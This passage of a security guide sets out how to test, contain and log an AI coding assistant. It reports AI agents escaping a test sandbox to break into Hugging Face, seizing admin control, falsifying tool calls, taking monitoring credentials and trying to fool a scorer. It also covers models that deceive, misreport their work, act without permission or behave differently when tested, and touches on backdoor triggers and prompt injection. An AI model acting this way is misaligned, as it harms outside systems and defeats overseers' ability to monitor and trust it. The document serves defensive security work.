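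Time and spending limits also help against long attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The coding assistant's policy would stop a task after an hour or $5 of spending. An attacker could try again in another task, but would start with a new virtual machine and a new credential.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

To measure compliance, the team has to define what counts as a violation and record every action at the point where the system allows or blocks it. Task scores can't replace this record because a model may have broken rules to complete a task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

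Blocked attempts and completed violations need to be counted separately. If the assistant requests a forbidden address and the firewall blocks the request, the model misbehaved and the control worked. A run in which the assistant never requests a forbidden address doesn't test the firewall, which is another reason to test the controls with a script.

Suppose the assistant completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

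$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%. A service that handles 100,000 runs a day could therefore have about 100 violations a day and still be consistent with the test. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to tell. The team would need about 300,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one violation a day.

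Small tests prove much less. In AISI's July test, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no violations in a total of 44 runs. Even if all five had the same violation rate, that rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the team repeats each of 100 tasks 30 times, it gets 3,000 results, but a fault that appears only in an untested kind of task will never show up. In the worst case, when repeats always give the same result, the test is equivalent to only 100 runs and the bound is about 3%.

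Even a perfectly independent sample says little about an attacker. The bound applies to the average over the test inputs $D$, whereas the attacker looks for the input that is most likely to cause a violation:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{violation}]\quad\text{versus}\quad\max_x\,\Pr[\text{violation}\mid x].$$

The average can be below 0.1% while the maximum is 100%. For example, a rare backdoor trigger would probably never appear in the 3,000 test runs, but an attacker can include it every time. The team should therefore report tests with hostile inputs separately and state how many attempts the attackers had. Those tests can find weaknesses, but they don't bound what a better attacker could do.

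The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September simulation. Models can be good at working out where they are. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent called OpenClaw, running inside a sandbox, identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

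A model that detects a test might follow the rules more carefully, or it might break them because it thinks the targets aren't real. AISI couldn't establish how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Counting violations in the live service avoids the problem of artificial tests. The team can use the record of blocked attempts to compare the assistant's behaviour in testing and in production. If the assistant requests forbidden files in one run out of 10,000 in testing but one out of 500 in production, the tests underestimate how often it does so. A firewall that blocks an address is even more useful, because it works equally well whether or not the model recognises a test.

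### A release stopped because of behaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Rai cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done.

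Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But it could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services when this was unsafe. A decision based on capability alone would have favoured releasing it.

Neither report gives a violation rate or the threshold OpenAI applied, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would keep the same base model, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

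The decision didn't cover the whole 6.1 generation. On 26 October, OpenAI published safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model had been tested on whether it respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The company was now relying on an enforced limit as well as on the models' behaviour, at least during training.

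It is less clear that the new model behaves better than the earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests. The blogger argues that matching an earlier score therefore indicates a decline, because the tests become more misleading. The concern is reasonable, but the quoted findings don't show how much recognising tests changed the model's scores.

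### The cost of strict limits

Strict limits make an assistant less useful. Without internet access, the coding assistant can't read the latest documentation for a software library. If it stops whenever it is unsure what it is allowed to do, developers will have to finish more of the work themselves. According to Digital Trends, Jain told the Journal that it is still hard to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

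Too many approval requests can also weaken security. Suppose 20 developers each run 50 commands a day through the assistant and have to approve every one. At 15 seconds per approval, the team spends more than four hours a day on approvals, and people may start approving commands without reading them. Some might switch to an unapproved assistant without these limits.

AISI's July incident is evidence of pressure to relax limits that make a system less useful, although in that case the operator relaxed them, not frustrated users. AISI opened the internet connection because agents needed to download tools and it wanted a realistic test. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and later acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its new approach is to build finer network controls into these tests and to require a reason for granting internet access.

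The NCSC's deputy technology chief gave similar advice to organisations in general, recommending that they remove internet access from services that don't need it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The coding assistant needs software packages and documentation, which an internal copy can supply without a connection to the wider internet.

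The team can require human approval only for the few actions that could do lasting damage, and let the assistant work freely inside its virtual machine. The team can also review denied requests each week. If developers keep asking for the same documentation site, adding a read-only copy gives them one less reason to bypass the policy.

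## What must be recorded to detect and investigate an attack?

When the firewall stops the coding assistant from reaching a forbidden address, the team still needs to find out why the assistant tried. The cause might be a planted instruction, a tampered chat template or a developer who asked for a web page. Many teams already monitor their models, but mainly to check whether the answers are getting worse. Security observability needs different records, showing who changed the system and what it then did.

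### Why a performance chart can miss an attack

Performance monitoring checks for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the quality of its answers. The coding-assistant team might chart how often developers accept the assistant's code. If they accept 80% of 100,000 answers a week, chance moves the weekly figure by about 0.13 percentage points (one standard error). An attacker who uses a backdoor ten times in a week can lower it by at most 0.01 points. The drop would probably be smaller, because the attacker wants the insecure code to look normal and developers would accept some of it.

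An attack large enough to show on the chart can be mistaken for drift. Suppose the company starts a project in a new programming language in the same week that an intruder edits the chat template, and the acceptance rate falls to 74%. The team might blame the unfamiliar language and retrain the adapter on more examples. Retraining would leave the edited template in place, and the new release might overwrite files that an investigator needs. A record of configuration changes would show that someone edited the template on Tuesday without approval.

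Performance monitoring tools often keep only a sample of requests, because a random 1% is enough to estimate an average. But if the team kept only a random 1% of its security records, it would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten uses of the backdoor.

### The events to record

For the coding assistant, eight kinds of event cover the path from the stored model to its effects on other systems.

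| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Registry reads and writes | The account, the time and the digest of each file | Who copied or replaced a model |
| Model loading | The digest of every file the server actually loaded | Whether the approved version was running |
| Configuration changes | The old and new values, and who made the change | An altered system prompt, sampling setting or firewall list |
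| Prompts | The exact text after the chat template has processed it | An instruction the developer never wrote |
| Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, its result and the policy's verdict | What the assistant tried to do |
| Process launches | The program, its arguments and the program that started it | What ran on the machine |
| Outbound connections | The destination, the amount of data and the firewall's decision | Whether code or credentials left the company |
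| Approvals | The person, the decision and the digest of the change | Whether someone agreed to exactly this change |

The record of which model was loaded has to come from the files in use, because the server can load a different version from the approved one named in a configuration file. Prompts have to be recorded at the last step before the model, because an altered chat template adds its instruction after the developer has sent the message.

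The assistant's own transcript isn't enough for the last four rows, because a program inside its virtual machine may be able to alter it. The team should collect these records from outside the virtual machine, using the service that runs the tools, the host machine, the firewall and the approval program. If the transcript shows one command and the host recorded another, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

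The team can find gaps in its list of recorded events by checking it against ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. For each technique that could affect the coding assistant, at least one event on the list should show that it has been used.

### One identifier for each request

These records usually end up in different systems. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a Taiwanese developer's blog post, describes an on-call engineer with four screens open. One shows a package service contacting an unfamiliar address, another a short-lived job reading a credential, a third an unusual use of that credential, and the fourth a new program starting. Each event looks minor on its own, and the screens don't show that all four belong to the same task.

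A shared identifier links the records that different systems keep of the same task. The service that receives a developer's request generates a random identifier and passes it to every later step, and each system writes it into its records. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting these records, calls this identifier a trace ID. It also gives each step a span ID and records which step started it, so software can rebuild the task as a tree of steps.

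OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, with standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool called. One search can then find records from different vendors' tools. The team should check whether its tools also record the processed prompt and the digests of the loaded files, and add custom fields if they don't.

Firewalls and operating systems don't normally record which request caused a connection or a process launch. Each of the assistant's tasks has its own virtual machine and credential, so the team can record which ones belong to each request. Registry writes happen before any request arrives, so the team uses the digest of the loaded file to connect them to the task instead.

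With these links, the team can investigate the command that deleted part of the company's code. The team searches for the request identifier and compares the processed prompt with the developer's message. If the prompt contains an extra instruction and the template's digest isn't on the approved list, someone tampered with the template, and the registry record shows which account replaced it. If every digest is correct but an earlier tool call opened a file containing the instruction, the cause is prompt injection. If the records contain no such instruction, the team can use the deployment record to replay the request and see whether the approved model produces the command by itself.

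### Keeping an intruder out of the logs

An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence, so the machine should send its records to a separate log service as soon as it creates them. The service should let the machine's account add records but not change or delete them. The people who administer the service should not also run the assistant, since an insider might otherwise control both.

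A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Let $e_i$ be the $i$-th record and $H$ a hash function. The log service stores each record with

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the service joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the log service could recompute the whole chain, so the service should also send the latest hash to an independent system, perhaps every hour. The intruder can then rewrite only the records since the last copy without anyone being able to prove it.

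Append-only storage doesn't stop a compromised machine from sending false records or none at all. Numbering the records reveals gaps in the middle of the sequence. If each machine also sends a regular "still running" message, the team can tell when one has stopped reporting and should treat that as an alarm.

### Ten attacks among ten million requests

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in a scan of a public hub for backdoors, because attacks can make up a much smaller share of the traffic. Suppose there are ten attacks among ten million requests. A detector catches a share $d=99\%$ of attacks and wrongly flags a share $f=0.1\%$ of ordinary requests. With attacks making up a share $r=10^{-6}$ of the traffic, the chance that an alarm is real is

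$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{dr}{dr+f(1-r)}\approx 0.001.$$

The detector produces about 10,000 false alarms and ten true ones. If each takes five minutes to check, the team will spend more than 830 hours on them. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, because nearly all the work comes from the false alarms.

Requiring two detectors to flag a request before raising an alarm sharply reduces false alarms. Suppose the second detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. If the two make mistakes independently, only about ten of the first detector's 10,000 false alarms will remain, along with about nine of the ten attacks, so nearly half of the alarms will be real. In practice, the same unusual but innocent event often triggers both detectors. If the second one flagged 5% of the first one's false alarms, 500 would remain.

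The best combinations use signals that rarely occur together in normal work. knightmare gives the example of installing a software package, which coding assistants do routinely, but which is much more suspicious if the installer then contacts an address outside the approved list.

The more actions a task contains, the more likely it is to raise a signal, whether or not it is an attack. If each malicious action has a 1% chance of raising a signal, an attack of 300 actions has a 95% chance of raising at least one. If each ordinary action has a 0.1% chance, 26% of ordinary tasks of the same length will also raise at least one. The team therefore needs to compare the number and type of signals in each task rather than react to the first one.

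Some alerts avoid most of this problem because they depend on a rule. The server should never load a file whose digest isn't on the approved list, so a single case justifies waking someone up. So does any use of a decoy credential, which the team leaves on a machine even though no legitimate program needs it. Other violations of the runtime policy can be innocent, such as a blocked request for a documentation site, so the team can count those and investigate when a task produces many.

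Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, claims that its existing rules cover the types of behaviour seen in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. That may be true, but a rule helps only if someone receives its alerts and acts on them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated while they took ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal software store, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

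According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion from a combination of security signals in its own records. It uses a language model to help separate such signals from daily noise. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as later saying that staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems, and that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts.

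The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response had been too slow. According to knightmare, Hugging Face's tools had linked some of the signals but failed to bring them to the attention of the engineer on duty.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident then describes three alerts.

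| Date | What raised the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, and advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 5 July | The software store had failed under heavy agent activity | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
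| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. More logging would not have fixed the failure to act on the June alert. Two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, staff had already identified the test, the message board and the route through the network. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know the board existed or understand why the messages mattered.

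Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked.

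Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same outside account. The two companies had no shared request identifier, so these matching details served instead.

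Attribution came four days after the public disclosure and nine days after the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face production machine. It might have been faster if, on 17 July, OpenAI had compared its earlier alerts with Hugging Face's account. But the 16 July disclosure didn't include the credentials or addresses that later matched, so OpenAI would have had to ask for them.

### What the records could and couldn't show

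Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. An extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' own logs, in a code sandbox they had used, and matched them to its platform's logs. It was fortunate to have the agents' logs. If the attackers had deleted them or kept them on their own machines, Hugging Face would have had only its platform's logs.

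There were too many actions to read by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish them from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from reaching another company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave it access to a model without them. A team that plans to use AI in an investigation should test a suitable model beforehand.

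METR had much richer evidence than Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The evidence still had several gaps:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR had to estimate those times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
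- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had been reset, and an unknown number ended early. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made at least one tool call look like a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.
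- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages but can't rule it out.

OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify tool calls, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is compatible with METR's finding if the monitors read a separate record of what ran. The coding-assistant team should keep such a record to guard against falsified tool calls, with an exact time for every action.

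OpenAI had also given many test runs the same credential for the software store, so the account name alone couldn't identify the agent behind an action. A separate credential for each task, which the coding assistant already has, would have made the agent easier to identify. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with monitoring, which is a good reason to keep control of the logs separate from the systems they cover.

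Hugging Face and METR explained the attack differently because they had different records. Hugging Face, which could see mostly actions, concluded that the attacking agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's evidence on motive is stronger, but its conclusion is still uncertain because it relied on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view.

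Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing, and is adding decoys and more sensors to its research machines. It says the current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is a weak test of the monitor, because OpenAI revised it after learning what the attack looked like. A new response rule may matter more. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which would probably have stopped the tests in June.

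### What detailed logs cost

Full logs are a risk in themselves. The coding assistant's prompts contain the company's source code, developers' private questions and sometimes passwords pasted by mistake. An intruder who reaches the log service could get all of this in one place. Developers may also object to a system that records everything they ask, particularly if managers can use the logs to judge their work.

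Storage is rarely the main expense, since ten million prompts averaging 200 kilobytes take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Analysis can cost far more. METR used roughly $400,000 of free AI credits to investigate the July incident, about $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so a typical coding task would cost much less to examine.

The team can reduce the risk by limiting the sensitive content it records. knightmare advises against copying full prompts and secrets into monitoring data, and suggests recording a digest of a tool's arguments and a reference to any secret. An investigator can use these records to connect events and confirm that two commands were identical, but can't use a digest to find out what an unknown command did. An attacker could also guess short or common values and compare their digests, so the team should use a hash that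 requires a secret key.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two sets of records. The first, which staff can search every day, contains times, identifiers, digests, destinations and policy verdicts. The second contains the full prompts and commands, encrypted after software has removed any passwords it recognises. Opening the second set should require two people and a stated reason, and the log service should record each access. The company should tell developers what it keeps and forbid managers from using the records to assess performance.

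How long to keep records depends on how late the team might discover an attack. OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote to its software store to 20 April, three months before it connected them to Hugging Face. If it had deleted all such records after 30 days, it would have lost the record of that first file. The coding-assistant team could keep the first set for a year and the full text for 90 days. Keeping the first set for a year would also help with poisoned data, since the team may need old loading records to find out when an affected model was in service. Once an alert looks serious, the team should suspend deletion for every task that might be involved.

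## Which controls should come first?

Few organisations can introduce signed manifests, lineage records, isolation, replay and detailed logging all at once, so they have to choose an order. They can compare controls by asking the same five questions about each one:

- Which security objective does it serve?
- Which failure does it prevent or reveal?
- What must already be in place for it to work?
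- What does it cost in money, time and lost usefulness?
- What remains exposed?

A digest check at every model load supports artifact integrity by detecting any change to a file after approval. It needs a list of approved digests and a server that does not start when a digest differs. Hashing a 140 GB model adds about 70 seconds to each load, and every legitimate edit needs a new approval. The check does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the file when the team approved it.

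The value of a control also depends on which others are already running. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected yearly loss from failure $j$ without any controls, and let $r_{cj}$ be the share of that loss that control $c$ prevents. If the organisation already has a set of controls $S$, and they fail independently, adding $c$ is worth

$$V(c\mid S)=\sum_j \ell_j\,r_{cj}\prod_{k\in S}(1-r_{kj})-\text{cost}(c).$$

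Suppose the coding-assistant team estimates a 10% chance each year that a planted instruction makes the assistant send the company's code to a stranger, at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. A firewall that stops 90% of these leaks and costs $5,000 a year would save a net $40,000 a year. A filter for planted instructions that stops half of the leaks, at the same price, would save a net $20,000 by itself. Once the firewall is running, only $5,000 of expected loss remains, so the filter would prevent $2,500 of losses and cost $5,000. It might still pay for itself by preventing other failures, such as damage to files the assistant is allowed to edit.

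These figures are guesses, and most teams will have nothing better. Repeating the calculation with much higher and lower guesses shows whether the order changes. Attackers also adapt, so closing one route can make another more likely. Cost should still be part of the decision. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations that deploy AI to consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk.

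### From objective to evidence

A written policy is weak evidence that a control works. Better evidence comes from deliberately causing the failure that the control should stop.

| Objective | Control | Evidence that it works | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact integrity | Check every file against a signed manifest before loading | Someone changes one byte in a copy of each file in turn, and the server refuses to load it every time | Anything harmful in the files at approval |
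| Lineage | Record the digests of all inputs to every training, merging and quantization job | Staff pick a dataset at random and find every deployed model made from it | False or missing records from suppliers |
| Deployment reproducibility | Keep a deployment record and the last approved release | A colleague who didn't build the system restores it on a clean machine and gets matching probabilities | Faults in the approved system, which the copy repeats |
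| Controlled runtime behaviour | Isolate each task, limit its connections and give it a short-lived credential | A script inside the virtual machine tries a forbidden address, another repository and an expired credential, and all three attempts fail | Misuse of permitted access |
| Security observability | Send records to a separate log service and assign someone to answer alerts | In an unannounced drill with a decoy credential, someone responds in time and reconstructs each step | Events that no system recorded |

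The team should repeat these checks after major changes, because a new router setting or serving program can disable a control without any visible error.

### Controls that depend on other controls

Some controls are useless until another is in place:

- An alert on an unexpected digest needs an approved manifest, and someone must review the files before approving them.
- Tracing a poisoned dataset needs lineage records from before the incident. Finding out when an affected model was in service also needs loading records.
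- Replaying a suspicious answer needs a deployment record and, on a server that groups requests, the batch size at each step.
- Remote attestation needs approved digests to compare with the hardware's report.
- Linking an action to a particular task needs a separate credential for each task.

A team can introduce firewalls, file permissions and short-lived credentials before it knows anything about the model's origin, which is a good reason to start with them.

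Records should also start early, because nobody can create them afterwards. A company can't go back and record which version of a dataset it used last spring. The tool for searching the records can come later. If the company starts recording digests now and buys the tool in a year, it will be able to trace a year of training jobs.

A company can keep detailed lineage records private and show them to auditors and to customers who need them. NCSC warns that attackers who know which open-weight model a company fine-tuned can develop an attack on another model with the same parent and then try it on the company's model.

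### The coding-assistant team

The team runs a GGUF file that a stranger quantized, with its own adapter, and the assistant can run commands. A reasonable order is:

1. Restrict the assistant's access. The limits hold whether a backdoor, a planted instruction or the model's own judgement causes the bad action, and they don't depend on any other control.
2. Review the files, sign a manifest and check it at every load. This is cheap and blocks any later change to a file, including the chat template.
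3. Send records to a separate log service and name the person who answers alerts. The access limits will block some attacks, and the team needs to know when that happens and why.
4. Record the adapter's lineage. An outsider would find it hard to poison the company's private code, so this prevents less damage than the controls above. It takes only a few lines in the training script, though, so the team can add it on the first day.
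5. Test with hostile inputs, such as instructions planted in repository files. By this point the tests can check the limits and the alerts as well as the model.
6. Keep a full deployment record and practise replaying answers. This helps an investigation but rarely prevents an attack.
7. Buy further accuracy tests.

The team still needs to run one ordinary accuracy test on each release, because it can reveal a wrong template or a harmful default in the serving program. More accuracy testing adds little security. At one cent per prompt, $20,000 would pay for two million more prompts, but the team would probably still miss one or two malicious answers among the ordinary mistakes.

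Packaging can reduce the work in the second step. OpenSSF notes that a model inside a larger product might not need its own authenticity check if the product's check covers it. The team could put the GGUF file, adapter and serving program into one container image and sign that, but it would have to sign a new image whenever any part changed.

The largest remaining danger is insecure code in the repository that the assistant is allowed to edit. The person who approves each merge is the main defence against it, so money saved on accuracy tests would be better spent on code review.

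### A company that only calls a hosted model

Suppose an insurance company uses a closed model on the developer's servers to draft replies to customers. The model can look up policies in the company's database. The company has no weights, template or training records to check, so its order is different:

1. Limit each lookup to the customer who wrote the letter, and have an employee send the reply. A letter could contain an instruction to reveal other people's policies. The company's own database service enforces the limit, so it works even if the provider has made a mistake.
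2. Protect the access key that identifies the company to the provider, and cap spending. Anyone who steals the key can use the service at the company's expense.
3. Log every request, answer, lookup and reported model name on the company's side. The provider's logs may be incomplete or unavailable after an incident.
4. Run the same test of quality and behaviour every week. This is one of the few ways to notice that the service has changed.
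5. Negotiate better terms, such as fixed model versions, notice of changes and attestation where the hardware supports it. Small customers may have little bargaining power.
6. Buy tools for verifying signatures and lineage. They come last because the company receives no model files.

Further accuracy testing ranks fourth here, higher than for the coding-assistant team, but the company should spend the money on repeated tests. If a service is right 90% of the time and the company accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing two weekly tests of 700 new questions each gives about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. Detecting a one-point drop equally reliably would take about 15,000 questions a week. Reusing the same questions would require fewer, because differences in difficulty cancel out, but a dishonest provider could learn to recognise them. The company can add a one-word fingerprint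 test for a few cents.

These tests can reveal a bad update or a switch to a cheaper model. They are no more likely than other accuracy tests to find a rare trigger, so the limits on lookups come first.

ETSI supports part of this list. Operators have to assess an outside provider before using it, and ETSI recommends that developers help them prepare for model changes, for example by offering preview access and numbered versions. The insurer can cite that recommendation in negotiations, even if the provider has no duty to agree.

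### A laboratory that trains and serves its own model

A laboratory manages the data, the training jobs, the weights and the servers, so it can use every control. It also has the most to protect, because it passes its mistakes on to its customers.

1. Contain training and test runs, and give staff a rule for stopping them. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, such a rule would have helped OpenAI more than additional logs.
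2. Record the lineage of every dataset and model from the first job onwards. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough at every model size in Anthropic's experiment, and repeating a large training run can take months.
3. Sign each model as soon as training produces it, and check the signature at every later stage. This protects against insiders as well as outside attackers.
4. Attack the model before release. The laboratory has the weights, the training data and the staff to do this well, while most of its customers have none of them.
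5. Give customers ways to verify the service, such as attestation or reproducible seeds.
6. Buy further accuracy tests.

The development network needs protection from the start. NCSC warns that starting a project in a loosely secured research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when the model becomes a product. ETSI requires developers to keep separate environments for development and tuning, with access limited to what each job needs. The laboratory can find a more detailed list in NIST's SP 800-218A, which sets out secure development practices for generative AI and identifies which model artifacts are critical for security.

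Laboratories already run many accuracy tests to decide whether a model is worth selling. Running more would do little for security and could encourage them to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of its behaviour.

### Sign, test or contain

All three lists put containment first, an order some specialists would dispute. CoSAI makes the strongest case for signing and urges organisations to adopt it as "a key improvement". OpenSSF also recommends signed reference models, but it describes machine-learning security as a layer on top of ordinary security, which should already be "robust and mature". Its advice is therefore closer to securing the basic systems first.

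A different view is that an organisation should attack its own system before buying any controls, then spend its money on fixing whatever fails. The tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support this, because they exposed behaviour that ordinary use might not have revealed for months.

Organisations that had incidents in 2026, including OpenAI, AISI and Hugging Face, mostly responded with containment and detection.

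The cases reported earlier allow a rough comparison of the three approaches.

| Case | Signing and lineage | Adversarial testing | Containment and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template edited after approval | Blocks the altered file | Misses it unless a tester uses the trigger | Limits the damage |
| Fake Privacy Filter repository | Rejects the unknown publisher | Doesn't help, because a separate script did the harm | Protects passwords if the user runs the script on an isolated machine |
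| Poisoned training data | Finds the affected models afterwards | Rarely finds the trigger | Limits the damage |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | No effect | Revealed the behaviour | Stricter network limits could have protected outsiders |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | No effect | The attack began in a test | OpenAI's isolation failed, and both companies responded slowly |

Containment is relevant in all five cases, but it is rarely enough on its own, and in the Hugging Face case it failed. An organisation that relies on containment therefore has to test it as rigorously as it tests the model.

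Signing helps in fewer cases, but it is the only one of the three that blocks an altered file outright. It also takes little enough work that most teams can introduce it soon after the access limits. Adversarial testing can find problems that nobody thought to prevent, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, since an attacker may choose an input that the testers missed.

These five cases are not a fair sample of attacks, because people notice an agent that breaks into another company more easily than a backdoor that inserts a security hole once a month. Silent tampering may be more common than the reported incidents suggest, which would strengthen the case for signing.

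The order also changes with the organisation's role. Someone who only publishes quantized models has no agent to contain, but thousands of people may download the files. That publisher should start by signing the files, because downloaders can't create a trustworthy signature on its behalf.

CoSAI overstates one benefit of signing models when it claims that producers become "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something fails. A signature can show that someone altered a model after release, which would help the producer's defence. But if the fault was already in the signed file, the signature would prove that the producer released it.

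### What published guidance asks for

Most published guidance is voluntary, unfinished or limited to certain systems.

| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF's guide | Voluntary | Mature ordinary security, then the most important tools that are easy to add |
| CoSAI's paper on signing | Voluntary, approved in September 2025 | Signatures for integrity, then lineage, then automatic policy checks |
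| NCSC's principles | Voluntary | No fixed order |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, adopted in December 2025 | No fixed order, but separates requirements from recommendations |
| NIST's control overlays | Outline from January 2026 | A complete set of ordinary controls, then additions for AI |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | An existing security programme, then priorities for AI |
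| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, but its duties don't apply yet | No fixed order, with separate duties for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

OpenSSF and NIST both assume that an organisation already has ordinary security in place. NIST (2026) is drafting overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the NIST baseline for systems where a failure would do moderate harm. That baseline includes least privilege, so an organisation that follows NIST will restrict access before it adds AI-specific controls.

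The outline's sample table includes least privilege, a baseline configuration, monitoring and measures to stop data from leaving. Integrity checks and provenance appear in a longer list of candidates. NIST describes the table as a set of examples and asks readers to suggest changes, so the split between the table and the list should not be read as a ranking.

The outline also covers only predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The coding-assistant team will need the later volumes on generative AI and agents. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But after an update on 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. The update renamed the project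 to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

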